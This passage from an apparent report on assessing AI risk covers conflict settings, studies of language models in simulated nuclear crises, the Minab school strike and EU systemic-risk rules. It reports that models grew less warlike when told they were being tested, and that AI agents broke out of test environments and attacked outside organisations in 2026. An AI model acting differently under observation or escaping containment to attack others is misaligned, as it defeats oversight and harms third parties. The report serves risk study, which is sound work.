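Conflict can raise all four factors in expected harm. Armed groups recruit people who would otherwise not have attacked anyone. When the police are busy fighting, each attacker can make more attempts. More attempts succeed when nobody maintains the defences, and each success does more damage when hospitals are already full. If war raises each factor by half in the poorly defended country from the earlier example, expected harm rises about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). If the model still doubles attackers' success, its marginal risk rises from $8 million to about $40 million a year, with no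 change in the model or its safeguards.

Some effects of conflict lower risk. For example, a power cut takes potential targets offline. Assessors need evidence for each factor, and conflict makes evidence scarce. Ireri and colleagues cite reports that Boko Haram fighters killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days. The upper estimate is about 13 times the lower one, and assessors would still have to estimate how much harm AI would add.

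War also leaves less time for people to check what a model recommends. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may shorten response times and make failures harder to correct. For military decision support and other high-risk uses, the federation recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system.

Opponents also adapt. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. According to Pentagon figures in the same article, Maven, a US military targeting system that runs on Palantir software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, so Maven may have improved, but a test in clear conditions will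 still overstate how well a system works against people who are hiding from it.

### Modelling grievances and reprisals

A simple threat model starts with an attacker who has a fixed goal. In a civil conflict, the number of attackers depends partly on what has already happened, because each killing gives someone a reason to retaliate. For these settings, Ireri and colleagues recommend *hybrid threat modelling*, which combines several techniques to represent how AI interacts with the conflict. The model should include grievances between groups, hostility between factions, outside support for armed groups, and whether people see the security forces as legitimate.

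Ireri and colleagues only outline the approach. Analysts applying it might use scenario planning to work out how a disputed election could turn violent, ask local experts how likely each step is, and use System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find where commanders could lose control of their troops. They would then connect the results with feedback loops.

Feedback loops matter because one attack can lead to several more. If, hypothetically, each attack provoked 0.8 further attacks on average, the first would lead to 0.8 more, those would lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 attacks, including the first.

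| Further attacks that each attack provokes | Total attacks, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

The violence doubles if AI-written incitement raises the average from 0.8 to 0.9, and halves if a trusted police force lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. At 1 or above, the formula gives no limit, and the attacks continue until something outside the loop, such as a ceasefire, stops them.

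In this example, a difference of 0.1 in people's readiness to retaliate doubles the result, and nobody can measure readiness that precisely. Hybrid threat modelling is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for predicting the number of deaths.

### Testing whether a model can inflame a local conflict

Ireri and colleagues also propose redesigning dangerous-capability evaluations around the risks of a particular conflict. They suggest testing whether a model can write incitement that exploits local ethnic or political divisions, give tactical or targeting information that could enable atrocities, or help someone acquire biological or chemical materials.

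To assess the risk of incitement, testers could ask the model in local languages for material that sets one group against another, and record how often it complies. People who know the conflict would then rate the results alongside real propaganda and text from older models, without knowing the source of each. They would judge whether each text picks the right grievance, uses expressions insiders recognise, and sounds believable.

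The real propaganda provides a baseline for judging what the model adds. A militia that already has skilled broadcasters gains little from a model that writes as well as they do, though it might gain the ability to produce far more material or to reach people in other languages. The test measures the quality of the text and the strength of the safeguards, but not how much violence would follow, because no ethical researcher would release the text.

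Risk assessment results from one conflict may not hold in another. A word that is ordinary in one country can be a call to violence elsewhere, so a filter that works in the first country may miss it. Models also write better in languages with plenty of training data, so a low risk score may mean only that the model writes the language poorly, and its successor may write it better. Even within one country, a test can go out of date when a faction splits or a new slogan spreads.

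The procedure transfers to other countries better than the results do. Testers elsewhere could keep the categories and the blind rating but replace the prompts and the raters.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments give the model the role of a government or its adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an influential one from 2024, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for imaginary nations. All five escalated, though less often than they acted peacefully, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to study other behaviour, including legal risk and regional bias.

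In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions, described in words, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

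Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's choice more severe and once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Each model filled only 14 of the 42 seats, so one game changes its percentage by seven points.

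*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered multiple-choice questions about them, five times each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

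The two studies report different rates of nuclear weapons use partly because they count it differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap may come from the different models, or from Payne's game, where models faced an active opponent and played leaders with assigned personalities.

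*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that was certain to win if it launched a nuclear weapon at an opponent unable to retaliate. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question. Five of the nine launched in most runs regardless of language. The Claude models launched less often in Japanese than in English.

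In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five conditions, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half the runs, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values".

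In all four studies, the results changed with the conditions of the test:

| Study | Change in conditions | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Games with a deadline instead of open-ended ones | Games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threat or use, average of eight models | 10% | 31% |
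| Touchent | Reasoning in Japanese instead of English | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when already winning | 93% | 37% |
| Chupilkin | Telling the model it is being tested | Willingness to start a war (0–100), average of 20 models | 20.7 | 7.3 |

Some of these changes may be reasonable. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries have different nuclear doctrines, so good advice for one may be bad for another. The deadline effect is also less certain than it looks, because Payne's games with and without deadlines used different scenarios.

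Differences between runs of the same question are harder to defend. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once could not know that the next answer might be the opposite.

Chupilkin's result matters most for risk assessment because all 20 models became less willing to start a war when an added sentence told them about the test. The sentence also changed their priorities, mainly by reducing the relative weight they gave to the chance of success and to public support. A developer that announces its test in this way may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold in use. The experiment does not show that the models were deceptive. It also can't show how they would behave in a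 real crisis, because even the version without the added sentence reads like an exercise.

The simulations' multiple-choice questions also leave out much of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. The researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison, so the study cannot show whether a model is more aggressive than the people it would advise.

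Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to inform such a decision, by summarising intelligence or drafting options, than to make it. Researchers could measure that influence with something like an uplift study, in which officers handle the same crisis with and without the model. Current experiments test the model without the people who would use it.

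### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN count of 157 deaths. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

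The US military used Maven to help select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The military used Anthropic's model Claude alongside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

Accounts of the cause differ in how much they blame the software:

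- **Old intelligence.** Officials told The New York Times in March that the error probably did not come from new technology and was more likely a common human one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform itself contained the alerts.
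- **Poor databases.** The Decoder describes flaws in the military's target databases and a missed note that the site was a school.
- **Too much reliance on Maven.** Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

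Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

The official findings do not settle what part AI played in the school strike in Iran. On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This does not by itself establish how much the software contributed. The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to the regional command in April. An official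 quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but Newsweek found that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

The explanations are compatible, since an old record does no harm if somebody acts on the warning about it. But each would lead an assessor to examine something different:

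| Possible cause | Would a more capable model have helped? | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence or poor databases | Only with access to newer information | Age of each record, and who has to renew it |
| Ignored warnings | Probably not | How often staff override alerts, and who approves it |
| Over-reliance on AI | It might have made people check even less | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
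| Too few staff | Possibly, by taking over routine checks | Time spent on each target |

Better software could still have prevented the strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, which could flag suspicious targets for a person to review. Such a check would catch a school missing from a military database. But if CNN's sources are right, people had already ignored alerts about old intelligence, so another alert might not have helped.

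Speed is a further risk because approving more targets can lead to more mistakes even if the error rate falls. Suppose analysts without AI approve 300 targets a day and 1% are mistakes, or three a day. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, there are five mistakes a day. A test that measured only the error rate would show an improvement. However, the figure of more than 1,000 targets in a day does not show that anyone rushed the decision about the school, because planners may have put it on the list long before the war.

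How much AI added to the harm depends on what the military would have done without it. If the site had been on the list for years, the military might have struck it anyway. If Maven moved it up the list, or replaced an analyst who would have looked for newer images, AI did add to the harm. The published accounts can't settle this, so Minab is much stronger evidence that the process around a model needs assessment than that AI caused the deaths.

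### Due diligence in conflict areas

Companies already have a method for assessing their effects on a conflict. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company should identify the harms to people that it causes, contributes to or is linked to. It should then act on them, track the results and report what it has done. It ranks harms by how serious they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to undo.

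In a conflict area, the company should also carry out *heightened human-rights due diligence*. The UN Development Programme and a UN working group describe this process in a 2022 guide, *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence for Business in Conflict-Affected Contexts*. The company studies who is fighting, why, and what could set off more violence. It then examines how its own presence affects the conflict, since a business that harms nobody directly can still strengthen one side.

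Facebook's experience in Myanmar shows the harm of accounting for armed conflict late. From August 2017, a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that people had used Facebook to spread hatred and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". A Reuters investigation that year found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts.

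Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, which consulted about 60 people in Myanmar and published its report in November 2018. BSR recommended that Facebook enforce its rules more strictly and preserve evidence of abuses. It also warned that the 2020 election was likely to bring more trouble. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. The advice was specific and practical, but it came more than a year after the mass expulsions began.

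Interviews with local people could give a model developer much of the information that a capability test lacks. They could explain which groups are at risk, which coded insults a filter should recognise, and which events, such as an election, call for extra monitoring. They could also report problems that the developer's staff would miss because they do not speak the language. Hybrid threat modelling needs the same information about grievances and factions, so one set of interviews could serve both purposes.

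Due diligence cannot supply a risk model with estimates of how likely an atrocity is or how much an AI model would add to that likelihood. Even after the violence in Myanmar, the UN mission on the country said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to it still needed independent investigation. A company can act without these estimates by ranking harms by severity, but it can't use the ranking to determine whether a safeguard has cut the risk by 10% or 90%.

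The method also depends on knowing who uses the product and how. A developer may never find out if it publishes its model's weights or, as Amodei's uncertainty about Minab shows, if its model runs inside a classified military system. Before signing a military contract, a developer could ask for access to investigations of civilian deaths and for the right to suspend the service if the customer stops checking old intelligence. If the military refuses, the developer should not count the military's review process as a safeguard.

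## Assessing systemic risk

A developer can ask one military customer how it will use a model, but some harms arise from thousands of customers using the same model. If most of a region's hospitals rely on it, a fault that a single hospital could manage may overwhelm them all. Researchers call this systemic risk. EU law gives the term a different meaning, so an assessment can cover one meaning thoroughly and miss the other.

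### Two meanings of one term

In risk research, systemic risk is harm that spreads or builds up through connected systems, as when one bank's collapse brings down the banks that lent to it. The original fault may be small, because most of the damage results from the connections between systems.

In the EU's AI Act, systemic risk is a legal category that brings extra duties for the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), break the Act's definition into three essential characteristics:

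- The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products built on it and their users.

Suppose a criminal uses a leading model to make a chemical weapon and attacks one railway station with it. EU law counts this as a systemic risk because chemical attacks are on the Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess. It isn't a systemic risk in the research sense, because the harm stays at the station and nothing else fails as a result.

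Suppose 100 banks use the same small program to score loan applications, and a fault makes them all stop lending in the same week. Businesses that can't borrow fail, and so do their suppliers. This risk is systemic in the research sense, but it falls outside the legal category because the program is not a general-purpose model.

Many risks fit both meanings, such as a computer worm built with a leading model. The Code mentions chain reactions only as a contributing characteristic, so a risk can qualify as systemic without them.

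The legal definition also covers only risks with a significant impact on the EU market. A disaster confined to Kenya may have no such impact, so a company could probably meet its European duties without assessing how well Kenya would cope.

### What a provider must do under the Code

EU law calls the company that puts a model on the market its *provider*, which is usually the developer. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, but doing so is not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Those that sign must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market.

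Providers begin by identifying risks. They must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power.

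The provider writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. It also gathers *model-independent information*, which isn't tied to any one model. Samwald and colleagues suggest looking at past incidents, forecasts, and market analyses of what other models can do. They also suggest interviews, surveys, and community consultations about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

Providers must use this information when they design their tests of the model. A provider that learns many hospitals run outdated software, for example, would have reason to test its model against outdated software as well as hardened targets.

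The provider then models the ways the AI model could lead to the harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. After release it must keep monitoring, for example by collecting reports from users or searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

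The Code lists possible sources of systemic risk for providers to consider. Many of them belong to the deployment environment:

| Condition listed in the Code | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| Number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors | How many people attempt an attack, and how often they succeed |
| Release and distribution strategy | Who can get the model, and with which safeguards |
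| Access to tools, computing power and physical systems | What the model can do, and how much damage it can cause |
| Number of businesses and people using the model | How many people a single fault reaches |
| Level of human oversight | Whether anyone catches an error in time |
| Vulnerability of the social or ecological environment | How often attacks succeed, and how much harm follows |
| Interactions with other AI systems | Whether a fault spreads from one system to another |

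The list covers exposure and vulnerability but not coping capacity, such as spare hospital beds. It is not exhaustive, so providers can add coping capacity themselves. They must take what they learn into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they can define their risk tiers by capability alone. A provider could therefore study the environment carefully and still base its decision mostly on test scores.

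### State-of-the-art methods, without a definition

Providers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model and estimate systemic risk. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. It doesn't name a method, and Jackson and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on one either.

The Code is just as open about how providers report risk estimates. It allows one provider to call a risk "moderate" and another, with an equally capable model, to report a yearly chance of 1–5% of damage between €1 billion and €10 billion. The second estimate implies an expected loss of between €10 million and €500 million a year, which a regulator can compare with a limit. The regulator can't tell from the word "moderate" whether the first provider's estimate is similar.

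Risk modelling for AI is developing quickly, which is a good reason not to prescribe a method. One written into the Code in July 2025 might already be out of date. Providers must keep a justification for the methods they choose and show it to the regulator on request, so a working definition could emerge from individual cases. Until then, providers can't be sure their methods are good enough, and outsiders can't easily prove a method inadequate.

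### What the Commission did in 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). During 2026 the Commission clarified how it would use that authority, but it did not specify which modelling methods it would accept.

On 17 July the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how data on real-world use could support monitoring and complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. They also discussed *marginal-risk clauses*, which deal with cases where a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Otherwise each company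 could use the others' models as its baseline, and the whole industry could gradually lower its standards.

Three days later the European Commission adopted rules for its own evaluations of models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

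The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice".

An early test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

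The same sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers accidents during testing. If the Commission's view prevails, providers may have to assess the environment around a model while still testing it, including which outside organisations the model could reach.

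### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

One candidate for a state-of-the-art method adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the approach used in the 1975 study of reactor accidents. Engineers can estimate how often each part of a reactor fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore keeps the structured search for ways a disaster could happen but changes how assessors carry it out.

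Assessors work through a taxonomy of *aspects* so that they don't consider only the best-known dangers. The aspects are the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do), and the areas of life it could affect. In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors ask how the aspects interact, and how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. For example, a model with detailed knowledge of drugs might help a poisoner, and one with too little might recommend a fatal dose.

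Assessors then trace pathways forwards, from an aspect of the system to the harm it could lead to in society, and backwards, from a harm to the features of the system that could make it possible.

Too few AI disasters have occurred to calculate precise probabilities, so assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which might cover a factor of ten. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers can compare with their criteria for acceptable risk.

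SaferAI's six-step cyber method examines a few chosen scenarios in detail, while this taxonomy-based method is designed to reveal entire categories of harm that those scenarios leave out. Covering more categories leaves assessors less time for each pathway. The taxonomy also can't guarantee completeness, because assessors may consider the right category and still not think of a particular harm.

### A pathway through hospitals that share a model

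Suppose that hospitals in a region use an AI model to sort patients' messages by urgency. All the figures in this example are invented. Working forwards from the model, assessors might find this pathway:

1. The developer updates the model for all its customers overnight.
2. The new version marks some descriptions of a heart attack as routine.
3. Every hospital using the model makes the same mistake the next morning.
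4. Nurses rarely check messages marked as routine, so nobody notices.
5. Patients get worse at home, then arrive at emergency departments all at once.

The assessors work backwards from overcrowded emergency departments and ask what could make many hospitals fail on the same day. The hospitals share an electricity grid, a phone network and an AI model. The assessors then look for other products that use the model and find the ambulance service's dispatch software and the hospitals' backup message sorter. Different companies sell these products under different names, so an assessor who only worked forwards from the main message sorter might have counted the backup as a safeguard.

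The assessors put each uncertain step in a band:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A faulty update of this kind occurs in a given year | 1–10% |
| If it does, nobody notices for at least a day | 10–100% |
| Enough hospitals use the model to overwhelm the others | 10–100% |

Multiplying the low ends gives a yearly chance of 0.01%, and multiplying the high ends gives 10%. This thousandfold range is too wide to be much help in making a decision. But the last row is a fact that assessors can check. If a survey finds that 80 of the region's 100 hospitals use the model, that step becomes almost certain and the overall range narrows to 0.1–10%, which makes the estimate ten times more precise without further testing of the model.

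Recording assumptions also makes an estimate easier to revise when conditions change. This estimate assumes that the developer updates every hospital at once. If the developer starts updating five hospitals a week before the rest, the assessors know which part of the calculation to redo.

Average failure rates can hide this kind of shared dependence. Suppose each model is out of action on 1% of days, different models fail independently, and the working hospitals can take patients from up to ten that are down. The table shows what happens if the 100 hospitals divide themselves equally between different numbers of models:

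| Models in use | Hospitals down on an average day | Days a year with more than ten down | Days a year with all 100 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | Practically none |
| 100 | 1 | Practically none | Practically none |

The average is the same in every row, so an assessor who looked at one hospital at a time would see no difference. Moving from one model to two reduces total failures to about one every 27 years. But it doubles the number of days with more than ten hospitals down, because either model's failure is now enough to cause such a day. A wider choice of suppliers helps most when each group of hospitals sharing a model is small enough for the others to cover.

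Ten AI models used in the same region may still fail together, because they might run in the same data centre or have learned the same error from similar training data. Counting brands can therefore make the region look better protected than it is.

### Harm that builds up slowly

An event tree, a standard tool of probabilistic risk assessment, starts with a triggering event, such as a power cut at a reactor. Some harms have no such event because they build up gradually. For example, nurses who rely on AI to judge how urgently patients need care get less practice at judging it themselves. If the share of serious cases they can spot unaided falls by 2% a year, it will be 18% lower after ten years.

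The Code's reporting rules work better for sudden accidents than for slow declines. A provider must state, at least approximately, when a serious incident started and ended, and describe the chain of events that led to it. The first report is due two to 15 days after the provider learns that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm. Monitoring after release is more likely to detect a slow decline in the nurses' skill, but only if somebody measured it before they began using AI.

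Gradual harms can also make sudden ones worse. Suppose nurses working without AI at first miss 10% of serious cases and spot the other 90%. After the ten-year decline, they spot about 74% and miss 26%. If the model then fails for a day, they miss more than two and a half times as many serious cases as they would have at the start, even though the model is no less reliable. Assessing gradual and sudden harm as separate risks would leave this out.

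### Shared causes and partial views

Several companies can cause a harm that none of them could prevent alone. Suppose nurses use models from five providers, and their skills decline by the same amount whichever model they use. If one provider withdraws, its customers switch to the other four and the decline continues. Each provider's marginal risk is therefore close to zero, even though the five together cause all of the harm. A government that added up the five results would wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

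This harm may also fall outside the legal category because it is arguably not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older and weaker models could erode nurses' skills just as well.

A provider also cannot see everything that depends on its model. The Code requires it to document how the model fits into other AI systems, but only as far as it knows. In the hospital example, the developer might know that it supplies the message sorter but not that another company's backup uses the same model. It is even less likely to know which hospitals use competitors' models or how many spare beds they have.

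Samwald and colleagues encourage providers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models and to share information for risk assessment. This would fill some of the gaps, although companies may be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists.

### Should developers or public authorities assess systemic risk?

A public authority is better placed than a single provider to study shared dependence, because it has no sales to lose if the findings are alarming and it can put the same questions to every provider. Central banks do something similar when they test how a group of banks would withstand the same recession.

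The EU has some of what it needs to assess systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts who support enforcement, a secure tool for whistleblowers, and a way for companies that build on a model to report its provider. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the systemic risks from a model change significantly across the EU. This could let it respond if a model that was safe with a few customers becomes one that most hospitals depend on.

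Authorities may lack the staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Authorities can also be slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and more than four months later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

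The case for keeping the duty on developers is that they know their models best and can act soonest. They can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, and delay the release or add safeguards if the results are bad. They also earn the profits, so it is fair that they pay for the assessment. If an authority took over the duty, a developer might treat official approval as the end of its responsibility and stop looking for problems.

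*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether various measures would be effective. Depending on the type of risk, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, 62–87% agreed about independent audits before release, and 70–91% agreed about incident reporting and the sharing of security information. These are opinions about measures that few companies had fully tried at the time, so they can't show how much any measure reduces risk.

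The strongest argument for dividing the work is that each side has information the other lacks. In the hospital example, the developer can estimate how often an update will go wrong and can release updates in stages. A health ministry can find out which hospitals use which models and how many patients the unaffected hospitals could take. It could then run a drill in which every hospital using a given model works without it for a day. To plan the drill, the ministry would need a register of the AI models that essential services depend on, including those built into other companies' products. Hospitals can't supply that information unless their software suppliers have to tell them which model each product uses.

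## Release decisions when conditions keep changing

A register of the AI models that hospitals depend on would need constant updating, and so does a risk assessment. A developer assesses a model at one moment, but people go on using it while the conditions around it change. In the invented example of the poorly defended country, the model raised attackers' success rate from 4% to 8%. Each row below changes one condition after release and leaves the model itself untouched:

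| Change since the assessment | Yearly harm without the model | Yearly harm with the model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| New tools raise the success rate with the model to 12% | $8 million | $24 million | $16 million |
| Attackers learn to make twice as many attempts with the model | $8 million | $32 million | $24 million |
| A rival releases an equally capable model | $16 million | $16 million | Zero |
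| Hospitals patch as fast as in the well-defended country | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |

After the rival's release, the marginal risk is zero, although the country suffers as much harm as before.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers may also have to update safeguards as new methods of attack appear, even if a model's capabilities stay constant.

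Developers mostly retest on a schedule or when their own models change. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, using information up to 30 days old, so that information could be seven months old before the next report replaces it. Anthropic publishes extra analysis between reports if, for example, it releases a significantly more capable model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds *alert thresholds*, which warn that a model may reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. Google may also test more often if progress speeds up.

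Developers can leave safeguards off when their view of a model is out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires new monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. This monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs.

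### Preparing society before a capability spreads

Developers can limit what a model does and who can use it, but those limits matter less once many others can build a similar model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

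The argument starts from falling costs. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Governments would struggle to supervise ever smaller developers, and some countries would probably stay permissive. Restrictions also hinder good uses, since a model that refuses questions about virology is less useful to people fighting disease.

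Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation, using the example of a criminal who sends employees personalised emails to get into a company's network:

| Kind of adaptation | Example | Factor in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Number of actors and attempts |
| Defence | Train staff to spot fraudulent emails | Probability of success |
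| Remedy | Plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful | Damage per success |

The last column links their categories to the four-factor formula. Because the factors multiply, several modest measures can together reduce harm substantially. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut one factor by 30%, yearly harm in the poorly defended country would fall from $16 million to about $5.5 million, less than before the model's release. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help people think of options and do not claim that any particular measure works.

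Adaptation takes time, so it matters how soon a capability spreads. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Halstead and Righetti estimate that open models are about six months behind the leading ones, and many of the forecasters they surveyed doubted that a four-month head start would be long enough for defenders.

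Capabilities also spread to cheaper hardware. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) found that, among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for an average score of 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that continued, a skill that now takes a model with 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would take one with 30 billion a year later. Models below that size increasingly run on consumer devices. But the best model in the data scored only 52%, so the trend may not hold for the most advanced skills. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the tests.

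Puri also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns such as disinformation and voice-cloning fraud. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any campaign in the study. The ordinary business and research tasks that Puri examined needed more, so a limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also block those tasks.

### How developers respond to a rival's release

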